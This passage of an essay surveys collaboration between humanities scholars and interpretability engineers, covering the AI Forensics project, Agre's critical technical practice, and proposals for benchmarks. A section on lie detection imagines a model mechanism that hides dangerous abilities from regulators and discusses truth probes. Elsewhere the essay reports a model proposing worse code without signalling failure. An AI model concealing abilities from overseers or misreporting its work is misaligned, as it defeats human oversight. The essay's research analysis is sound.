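The project reported encouraging results on tabular data and then turned to images and larger networks. It lists no benchmark among the subproject's outputs. Most of the outputs are papers about sparse autoencoders, including BatchTopK, a version that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, so a difficult token can use more features than an easy one. These papers may well be more useful than a benchmark for toy networks would have been, but their readers are engineers who already run such models, whereas the toolkit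 was also meant for humanities scholars and civic groups.

### Dare's "Untoolkit"

Dare writes that she "inherited the imperative to research mechanistic interpretability" and did not assume that artists, actors and designers mean the same thing by the term as engineers do. In response, she made the "AI Untoolkit", a collection of exercises, jokes, drawings and artists' books. *AI Forensics Untoolkit* also provides apps and whole volumes of synthetic pizzas, celebrities and mugshots.

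In *AI Forensics*, Dare describes workshops she gave in 2024 at Camberwell College of Arts in London. The students photographed one another, and she trained an image generator on the portraits during the class. In the generated pictures, the students' lanyards had turned into sports medals. The prompt "K-pop fans" produced no men, and the students wondered whether this was because the group had few men. They were unusually well placed to ask, since they had taken every photograph added to the model that day. Repeating the exercise with equal numbers of men and women would have helped answer the question.

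Two weeks later, the students wrote their own benchmarks, which included that machines should "evoke hope" and promote peaceful coexistence with animals. Dare calls this worldbuilding "a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability", and AI Forensics' *Benchmarking* accordingly lists her subproject and Durham's under the same heading. But the students' list is a statement of values, whereas a Durham benchmark would be a measurement, so a network could score 0.8 on the loan test and still leave its users without hope.

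Some of Dare's technical claims would have benefited from an engineer as co-author. She wanted to demonstrate model collapse, the loss of coherence that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models. She gave a picture to the commercial generator RunwayML with the prompt "a row of faces", then repeatedly fed the result back in. Within half a dozen rounds, the faces had become pink dots. But nobody retrained the generator between rounds, so the experiment is more like photocopying a photocopy and can't show what happens to a model that learns from synthetic pictures.

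Dare also argues that linear regression is, as the name suggests, regressive, and that AI can therefore only return to the past. She is right that the name goes back to Francis Galton, who founded eugenics. But the method fits a line to data, and a line fitted to steadily rising rents predicts that next year's rents will be well above the past average. Dare notes that her views are not necessarily those of her partners. She also asks readers to test every claim before accepting it, and her colleagues in Durham could have helped her test this one.

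### Who wrote with whom?

Author lists offer a rough check on whether the disciplines worked together. AI Forensics' *Project timeline* and its pages for *Noura Al Moubayed*, *Leonardo Impett*, *Fabian Offert* and *Matteo Pasquinelli* list 32 publications from January 2023 to July 2025. This count excludes talks, podcasts and blog posts, and treats a preprint and its later conference poster as one publication. Of the 32, 13 are in computer science or medical computing, 15 in the humanities and three in design. The other, which Impett wrote with Valentine Bernasconi and Eva Cetinić, uses computation to recognise hand poses in early modern paintings.

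Ten of the 13 technical papers are on Al Moubayed's page, and none of those ten is on Impett's, Offert's or Pasquinelli's. The only publication on two of the four pages is *There Is a Digital Art History*, by Impett and Offert. Both work in the digital humanities, and they also wrote *Vector Media* together.

The venues are also separate. Durham's papers went to machine learning and language technology conferences such as NeurIPS and EMNLP, while Pasquinelli's history of AI, *The Eye of the Master*, went to the left-wing publisher Verso. The Kassel group presented its feminist approach to explainable AI at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, where engineers were at least likely to hear it.

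A count like this leaves out a lot. Impett, for example, combines two disciplines and was in Durham's computer science department when the project won its grant. The team held an internal workshop in Berlin in May 2024, and such conversations may change a paper without adding an author. Work on some publications, including at least part of Pasquinelli's book, must have begun before the grant. Computer scientists tend to publish more often than humanities scholars, so the totals for each field don't measure effort. Joint papers from the project may also still appear.

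A better test of collaboration is whether one group used another's methods. Offert, Kim and Cai did not examine the activations of their protein model, although their colleagues in Durham were working on sparse autoencoders in the same year. Simon and Zou, who had no part in the project, applied sparse autoencoders to a protein model. The project had the people for such a study, but ordinary career pressure may be part of the reason it didn't happen, since a young computer scientist needs conference papers and gains little from an essay on the history of biology.

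### The Berlin symposium

The project's members discussed their differences in public on 2 and 3 July 2025 at Trust, a venue in Berlin. In the programme of AI Forensics' *Interpreting intelligent machines?* (2025), the organisers asked whether traditional hermeneutics and the reverse engineering of neural networks share an act of interpretation.

The session on "vector epistemology" came closest to bringing critics and engineers together. Impett asked whether CLIP models vision or visual culture, Leask discussed sparse autoencoders and what might come after them, and a panel then discussed what kind of knowledge interpreting AI involves. Otherwise, the programme mostly grouped related approaches. One panel included Paolo Caffoni on tokenization as a measure of labour and Klumbytė on cartography, and another included Giulia Gandolfi on the history of correlation in medicine and Kornweitz on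 conflict prediction. Leask was the only speaker from Durham, and of the five principal investigators only Pasquinelli and Impett were on the programme.

The organisers' question has at least a partial answer. Someone who names a feature goes back and forth between a guess at its meaning and the passages that activate the feature. This is the same movement as the hermeneutic circle, in which readers understand the parts of a text through their idea of the whole and correct that idea as they read on. The two activities then differ, because the engineer can test the name by intervening on the feature. A critic who changes a line of a poem produces a different poem, and can learn what difference the change makes only by reading again.

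The organisers livestreamed the event and promised selected recordings. They also announced two books, a workshop and an anthology of "boundary concepts", which are ideas that several disciplines use but define differently. "Benchmark" would be a good example. *Vector Media*, which they had listed as forthcoming, came out in 2026. The AI Forensics home page mentions other recent publications, such as *New Materialist Informatics*, but no recordings, anthology or final report. The Volkswagen Foundation still lists the project as under way, although its end date has passed, so a final report may yet follow.

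### Semiotic interpretability

Pasquinelli's group also looked for a theory to connect the study of language models with the humanities. In June 2023 it held a colloquium on semiotics, the study of signs, to open what AI Forensics' *Interpretability* calls "a new chapter on interpretability research". The project reasoned that language models had, in effect, solved many of the tasks engineers set them, and concluded that interpretability needs a deeper definition, based on how signs work.

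In a paper for a seminar in Urbino, summarised in KIM HfG Karlsruhe's *seminari di semiotica* (2023), Pasquinelli says the debate about AI focuses too much on its similarity to people, when the differences between its form of knowledge and theirs are more interesting. He therefore describes AI models as highly complex signs with both iconic and indexical aspects, terms he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does, while an index has a causal connection to it, as smoke has to fire.

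The distinction is quite useful for trained models. The weight for "free" in a spam filter is an index, because particular emails pushed it up, and an icon to the extent that the pattern of weights resembles the way spammers write. In Dobson's classifier, the high weight for "pdf" was an excellent index, since it led him back to the comments in the transcriptions, but it was useless as an icon of ballads. Researchers can test a weight as an index by removing some texts and retraining the model to see whether the weight falls. They can test the weights as an icon by comparing them with ballads from another collection.

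The project connects semiotics with structuralism, which goes back to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. He held that a sign has its value only through its differences from other signs. Embeddings seem to bear him out. Suppose that "doctor" is at (1, 0) and "nurse" at (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. Turning the whole space by 90 degrees moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Every coordinate is now different, but the similarity is still

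(0 × −0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 0.8

The coordinates mean nothing on their own, and only the relations between the words remain. The abstracts for *Chat Token Vector*, a symposium organized by Pasquinelli's current university, Ca' Foscari University of Venice, go further and describe current AI as involving "a new variant of structuralism".

The parallel has limits. Later layers of a network depend on each embedding being in a particular place, so rotating the embeddings without adjusting the weights would produce nonsense. CLIP also links words to pictures, so it is not a closed system of words. Saussure was describing a language shared by a whole community, whereas Leask's group found considerable differences even between copies of one GPT-2 model.

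Semiotic interpretability is still mostly a programme, and the work described here gives engineers no procedure to follow. AI Forensics' *Semiotics* lists the colloquium, the Urbino paper, a strand called "Semiotic machinisation" and a study of machine translation as a process that creates boundaries and hierarchies between languages. Pasquinelli has continued the historical research with a 2026 article in *AI & Society* on the concepts of machine, organism and language.

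Peirce's theory could supply part of one. He held that a sign also needs an interpretant, the effect it has on whatever interprets it. Suppose an activation reliably differs between Spanish and French texts, but no later layer uses the difference. The activation would then be a sign for the researcher who noticed it but not for the network. Harding's conditions for representation include the same distinction, and engineers already know how to test for it.

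## Proposals for a shared method

AI Forensics brought critics and engineers together in one consortium, but most of its publications came from one group or the other. Philip Agre had earlier tried to do both kinds of work himself. He took a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 1988, became a social scientist, and then wrote about why combining the two had been so difficult (Agre 1997). Later proposals mostly divide the work between people with different training, and a few have led to experiments.

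### Agre's critical technical practice

Agre wanted AI researchers to question the assumptions behind their programs while they built them, and called this a critical technical practice. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, adds that the questioning should open up new technical possibilities. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, explains that Agre regarded AI as a mathematical form of philosophy, shaped by the metaphors of its time. On this view, an engineer who writes a program to plan a shopping trip also takes a position on how people act.

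The metaphor of planning bothered Agre most. AI researchers of the time assumed that people make a plan in their heads and then carry it out, much as a computer runs a program. They used the word "plan" narrowly when they wrote software, but so broadly when they talked about people that any orderly behaviour could count as the result of a plan. If somebody objected that people don't live by plans, the researchers thought he was denying that human behaviour had any order.

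He began by writing down small episodes from his own life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. He did this for about two years and named the patterns that recurred. He also read Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, but at first he struggled to understand them because he tried to read every text as the specification of a machine. He came to believe that AI should start from people's routine dealings with familiar surroundings, and that problem-solving inside the head was the wrong model.

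This led to two programs. RA moved blocks around in a simulated world, deciding anew what to do as the situation changed instead of making a complete plan. Pengi, written by Agre's fellow student David Chapman with some help from Agre, steered a penguin through a video game in the same improvised way. Both programs worked, but Agre later noticed that they repeated some of the assumptions he had wanted to get rid of. They viewed their worlds from above, as if from outside. RA's blocks were labelled with their names, so the program never had to identify them. Pengi had a more realistic form of vision but no body, so anything on the screen might matter at any moment, and it could keep track of an object only by following it around.

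He did not consider the programs failures, because he thought a technical difficulty could reveal a confusion in the whole field. His procedure for critics follows from this. A critic who believes a project misunderstands people should first work out what trouble the misunderstanding ought to cause in practice, and then look for that trouble in the system. If it is there, the researchers can rethink the problem and build again. If it isn't, the critic should ask whether the choice of test problems or some vague wording has hidden it, though the critic might also be wrong. This is stricter than humanities red teaming, because the critic says in advance what kind of fault to expect and why.

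The product is a working system and an analysis of where it runs into difficulty. Agre would have critics judge a project by how rigorously its builders deal with the difficulties in its design, even if the critics disagree with the project's underlying view of human nature.

He gives four reasons why this was hard to do inside AI. Researchers are unaware of many of their assumptions, and even those who see an alternative may not be able to turn it into a new technique. If they do, colleagues can describe the technique in the old vocabulary and conclude that it is nothing new. For instance, they can always describe an improvising program as one that executes plans. Finally, no technique works alone, so researchers who apply a new one to a real case have to borrow existing methods, which pull the work back towards the assumptions they set out to question.

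RA and Pengi illustrate the last of these problems. They also show how demanding the approach was for Agre, who had to learn two disciplines and stay on good terms with colleagues he thought badly mistaken. He left computing once he felt he had said all he could through programs, and he leaves it to others to judge whether his reform had any effect. The idea found readers in human-computer interaction, where Mateas announced a workshop on it for the field's main conference in 2004.

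### Benchmarks that start from close reading

After criticizing the casuistries, Offert and Dhaliwal propose three steps. The first, where they refer to Agre, is for critical AI studies to become more open to technical disciplines. The second is a humanities version of benchmarking that returns to close reading. They argue that literary scholars already know how to study complex things that depend on much inside and outside them, because literary texts are like this. They compare critics who skip this work to Wutz, a schoolmaster in a story by Jean Paul. Wutz is too poor to buy books, so he reads the titles in the Leipzig book fair catalogue and writes the books himself. The third step is for their colleagues to start debating method, and to set aside for a moment the fear that numbers will destroy the humanities.

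They say they can only hint at these steps and leave it to readers to carry them out or refute them. They don't specify who would write such a benchmark or what a good result would be. A possible starting point is an idea they take from Johanna Drucker, who describes an interpretation as reducing all possible interpretations to one.

Suppose that published critics are evenly divided over whether a poem's last line is hopeful or ironic. A group of scholars could ask a language model for 100 interpretations, read them all closely and sort them. If 95 were hopeful, the scholars would have learned something about the model without relying on a single reply or deciding which reading is right. They would still have to check whether the 95 replies give different reasons or repeat one phrase from a popular study guide. The result would be convincing if other scholars sorted the replies in much the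 same way and the imbalance also appeared with other poems.

### Philosophers and engineers

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific collaboration with engineers. Philosophers would clarify the concepts engineers use, and engineers, sometimes with philosophers, would turn the resulting distinctions into experiments. The collaboration would succeed if it led to better experiments and more careful conclusions. The paper applies this approach to three open problems.

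Williams and colleagues propose that engineers judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the network does. The best division may therefore depend on the task, just as biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. Engineers often look for a network's "true" features, and are disappointed when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several. Under this proposal they don't need a single correct dictionary, but they can still reject a bad one. For example, if an autoencoder creates a "blue square" feature only to lower its loss, that feature could fail to help predict what the network does.

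They also object to sharply separating the study of a model's insides from the study of its behaviour. Scientists usually begin with something that needs explaining, then use odd cases and failures to narrow down the possible mechanisms. This gives critics a role that the paper doesn't make explicit. Someone who has read hundreds of a model's stories and noticed that minor characters keep coming back to life has found a phenomenon for engineers to investigate.

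Another problem is the word "feature", which engineers use both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. With this distinction, engineers can ask separately which contents a model represents, such as a user's age, and whether a single unit or a pattern across many units represents them. Williams and colleagues add that talk of features tends to hide the difference between a concept and a whole statement. A model might represent "Paris" and "capital" without representing that Paris is the capital of France. Representing a statement is also different from believing it, since someone can represent "the house is on fire" as a fact or as a goal.

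The third problem is how to detect deception from a model's internal states. In philosophy, deceiving usually means intentionally causing a false belief, while lying means asserting something one doesn't believe. By these definitions, a model that writes fiction or makes a mistake is not lying, and it is disputed whether a model has beliefs or intentions at all. Even a reliable detector would leave open the ethical question of when a model should withhold information. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that hold back information, and removing all three would make the model worse. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care.

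### Two cases in which philosophy changed the experiments

The work on lying has already had a practical result. Engineers trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised poorly. A probe might work on "Paris is in France" and fail on "Paris is not in Germany". They also argued that information in the activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new data sets to address the first objection. To address the second, they altered the activations and checked whether the output changed accordingly.

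Levinstein and Herrmann have since proposed four criteria for calling a representation a belief, and they treat belief as a matter of degree. The criteria give engineers things to measure and make it easier to challenge a headline about what a model "knows", but they don't settle whether language models believe anything.

Williams and colleagues describe a longer exchange about introspection. Early studies checked whether language models described themselves accurately. But a model can do this because it has some access to its own states, or because it has read a great deal about similar systems. The philosopher Robert Long pointed this out, suggested ways to separate the two explanations, and later joined engineers in designing a test. They trained a second model on the first one's outputs and asked both to predict what the first would do. If the first model predicted 70 of its own answers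 out of 100 and the second predicted 60, the difference, rather than the score of 70 alone, would suggest that the first had information its outputs don't reveal.

In a later experiment, Anthropic researchers changed a model's internal states and asked whether it noticed. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald distinguished noticing a change from knowing what the change is about. They concluded that the experiment had established only that the model noticed a change. In both exchanges, a philosopher's distinction led to a different test or a narrower conclusion, which is the kind of success Williams's group has in mind. However, the group chose these examples to support its case, and it concedes that such exchanges are still uncommon.

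### Evaluation without a right answer

*Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) starts from tasks that have no answer key, such as writing letters and composing songs. The many co-authors include Dobson, as well as Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So, who classified haiku. The group complains that engineers treat culture as one more variable to measure, and names three difficulties that any evaluation of generated texts and pictures must deal with.

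They call the first situatedness, which means that the meaning of a work depends on its setting. A reader of *Huckleberry Finn* today relates to the novel differently from an American who read it when it first came out. Plurality means that several interpretations can be valid at once, so one community may see a bias where another sees a value. Ambiguity means that interpretations conflict, and that removing the conflict can do damage. A search engine has to treat "light" as meaning either brightness or weight, but a poet may want both.

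Kommers and colleagues derive three rules for benchmarks. An evaluation should run over several exchanges instead of judging one reply, include people, and measure the cultural context along with the output. They don't work through a full example, but letters of condolence would make a good one.

Under a conventional benchmark, two models receive the prompt "Write a letter to a colleague whose father has died." A hundred readers, 75 of them not religious and 25 religious, score the letters from 1 to 5, and the model with the higher average wins. A hermeneutic evaluation would report the two groups separately and let the conversation continue. The user might explain how the family mourns, and the readers, who now know this as well, would score the revised letters. Invented results could look like this:

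| | Readers who aren't religious | Religious readers | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first letter | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Model B, first letter | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Model A, revised letter | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.15 |
| Model B, revised letter | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The conventional benchmark scores only the first letters and ranks model A first, mainly because most of the readers aren't religious. The second evaluation shows that model A writes one kind of letter well but hardly adapts to what the user tells it, while model B uses that information well. Model B is the better choice for a hospice whose patients are mostly religious, even judging by the first letters alone, where model A has the higher average.

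A shared method would also treat ambiguity differently. Suppose that both letters contain the sentence "He is at peace now." Of 20 readers, ten think it refers to heaven and ten to the end of a long illness, but 18 find it comforting. The ambiguity is part of what makes the sentence suitable, since each member of the family can take it in their own way. An engineer who had asked the readers to label the sentence as religious or not might discard it because they disagreed.

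To include people as more than judges, the researchers would ask volunteers to write letters with a model's help, and would then compare these with letters written unaided. They would also ask the volunteers whether the letters still expressed what they wanted to say. If most volunteers sent the first draft unchanged, model B's ability to revise would be of little use to them.

Humanities scholars and members of the communities concerned would choose the situations and interpret the disagreements, and engineers would run the models. They would produce a profile of each model instead of a single ranking. Kommers and colleagues don't say how to tell whether a profile is better than a ranking. A reasonable test is whether the profile predicts how people will judge letters for a new family more accurately than the ranking does.

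The example also exposes a weakness, because dividing readers into religious and non-religious reduces culture to a variable again and puts a Catholic and a Buddhist in the same group. Finer categories would help only up to a point, so the researchers would also have to interview readers about their reasons, which costs far more than running a model on 1,000 prompts.

Some existing benchmarks follow parts of the programme. Kommers and colleagues cite one that measures how human-like chatbots appear. Behaviour that people interpret as social, such as building a relationship through empathic replies, emerged only after several exchanges. Another benchmark uses more than 10,000 annotations that reflect what people from a given culture expect. The first is better evidence for the proposal, because the older kind of test, based on single replies, would have missed the social behaviour.

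The theoretical part of the article is less convincing. It describes the attention mechanism of Transformers as an instance of the hermeneutic circle, because attention relates each token to the rest of the text. But in GPT-style models, a token's embedding doesn't depend on the tokens after it. If the last line of a poem reveals that the first was a joke, the embeddings of the first line stay the same, although later ones may reflect the joke. A human reader can go back and read the first line differently. The comparison fits BERT better, since BERT uses the words on both sides of a token. The three rules for benchmarks would be just as useful without this analogy.

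### Conditions for working together

In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) make eight claims addressed to AI researchers and propose a next step for each. For example, they ask researchers to say whether "culture" means a group of people or the things a group makes, and to stop looking for a representative data set, because every selection encodes a perspective. They also suggest asking at the start of a project whether a small model would be enough.

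Several projects of this kind are under way. Ted Underwood and his collaborators are training a language model only on nineteenth-century English writing, to run counterfactual experiments on the past. Unlike commercial chatbots, such a model can't repeat what later critics wrote about the period. Miguel Escobar Varela is adapting a model to transcribe a century of Malay-language newspapers. Humanities scholars choose the sources in projects like these, and the results are easier to judge than a general call for dialogue. Historians can check the transcriptions against the scans and see whether they learn anything from the nineteenth-century model that they don't learn from a large general model.

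The paper also deals with working conditions, which most of the other proposals mention briefly if at all. Klein and colleagues point out that humanities scholars usually teach more, earn less and have fewer sources of funding than engineers. They want humanities scholars to join projects from the beginning instead of just commenting on a finished paper, to appear as co-authors, and to receive money for their time, staff and students.

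Klein's group also doubts that philosophy can stand in for the rest of the humanities. In one survey of papers at FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, 11 per cent belonged to philosophy, and no other humanities discipline was prominent enough to have its own category. The group thinks analytic philosophy appeals to engineers because it generalises and isolates variables, as they do. This may also explain why the collaborations on belief and introspection went so well. Engineers can turn a definition of lying into an experiment fairly directly, but it is much harder to see how they should use an interpretation of one poem.

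Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues, a group that includes theologians and a computer scientist, lay groundwork for a shared method in *Assessing Deep Learning*. They explain deep learning without mathematics and then with it, before setting out a programme for the humanities. They worry that people confuse human and technical concepts, since engineers borrowed words such as "neuron" and "learning" from biology and some researchers now apply technical definitions of intelligence to people. Under the programme, humanities scholars would separate human from technological factors in ethical assessments, place the technology in a wider context and offer their own resources for the questions it raises.

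*AI Sprints* (Berry 2025) proposes a way of working that needs no engineer. In a data sprint, a team of programmers and subject specialists works intensively for a short time to produce graphs, timelines or networks that help them interpret their material. In an AI sprint, a researcher does much of this work in a rapid exchange with a language model, while keeping control of the questions and the interpretation. Berry tried the approach by developing software with Google's Gemini. The model kept suggesting more complicated and less functional code for a strategy that could not work, without indicating that anything was wrong.

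Berry calls the resulting illusion the competence effect. It is more dangerous with texts than with code, because bad code breaks while a bad interpretation may still sound plausible. If a researcher asks a model to sort interviews about insecure jobs into themes, it might suggest "financial stress" and "wellbeing". These themes sound reasonable but leave out the employers and political decisions that made the jobs insecure. Berry also admits that a sprint with a model may lose the arguments between colleagues that made data sprints productive, and he recommends combining the two kinds of sprint. As a simple safeguard, a second person could sort some of the interviews without the model and then discuss the differences with the researcher.

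### Objections

Bajohr sees no reason to expect a single method. His three knowledge interests support this view, since nobody would use the same procedure to find out who labelled a photograph, whether a network uses a feature and what a novel means. Offert and Dhaliwal don't really disagree, because they call for a set of methodologies. A single shared method is only necessary when people with different training make claims about the same thing. If a historian and an engineer both explain why a face recognition system confuses two women, they need to agree on what evidence would show that one of them is wrong.

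Some critics fear that collaboration will turn them into assistants of the industry they study. Agre's experience supports this fear. The paper on Pengi became widely known, and he thinks this was partly because the American military had just become interested in autonomous battlefield robots, for which improvising programs were useful. He could not tell whether military interests had influenced his work without his noticing. The letters of condolence raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a company could use the results to sell a more convincing letter-writer.

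Keeping a distance doesn't entirely solve this. A critic who publishes a model's embarrassing reply also helps the company fix it, and Offert and Dhaliwal remark that all users now take part in a kind of global red teaming. Kommers and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and see benchmarks as a way for humanities scholars to influence what engineers count as success. That seems right if the scholars can choose what to test and can publish results the company dislikes. Otherwise they risk what Klein and colleagues call extraction, in which technical fields take ideas from the humanities while the departments that produced them lose the means to continue.

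A funder's aims don't always determine the results. A foundation that supported military research paid for the first five years of Agre's graduate education, and it knowingly gave fellowships to several opponents of militarism. Agre spent many of those funded months reading phenomenology and literary theory. But he attributes this freedom to the unusual prosperity of the early AI laboratories, and a researcher on a one-year contract can't count on having it.

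Engineers may raise a more practical objection and ask which predictions the humanities improve. Agre heard a version of this from colleagues, who told him that if his ideas were better, he should write programs that solved problems better than theirs. One of his answers was that if every paper has to present a new system, many valid criticisms will never appear. He also noticed that AI researchers made scientific claims about human knowledge or learning, then defended them as engineers by pointing out that the program worked. A working program is good evidence of a useful design, but it doesn't establish that people think the same way.

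This answer is strong when the dispute is about people, but weaker when a critic claims something about what a model does, because such a claim implies predictions even if the critic doesn't state them. Williams and colleagues respond to the demand for proof by listing influential interpretability papers that cite philosophers. Citations are poor evidence, since the engineers might have got the same results without the philosophers. The case of the probes is better evidence, because Levinstein and Herrmann identified a specific failure and other researchers changed their experiments as a result.

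A direct comparison could test what the rest of the humanities contribute. An organisation would train a model with ten hidden faults, then give teams of engineers and mixed teams of engineers and critics the same time to find them. If the mixed teams found eight on average and the others six, engineers would have a reason to invite critics. The design favours the engineers, though, because it tests only for faults that the organisers thought of in advance. The organisers would also need to count real problems that nobody had planted, and have people outside both groups decide which of them matter.
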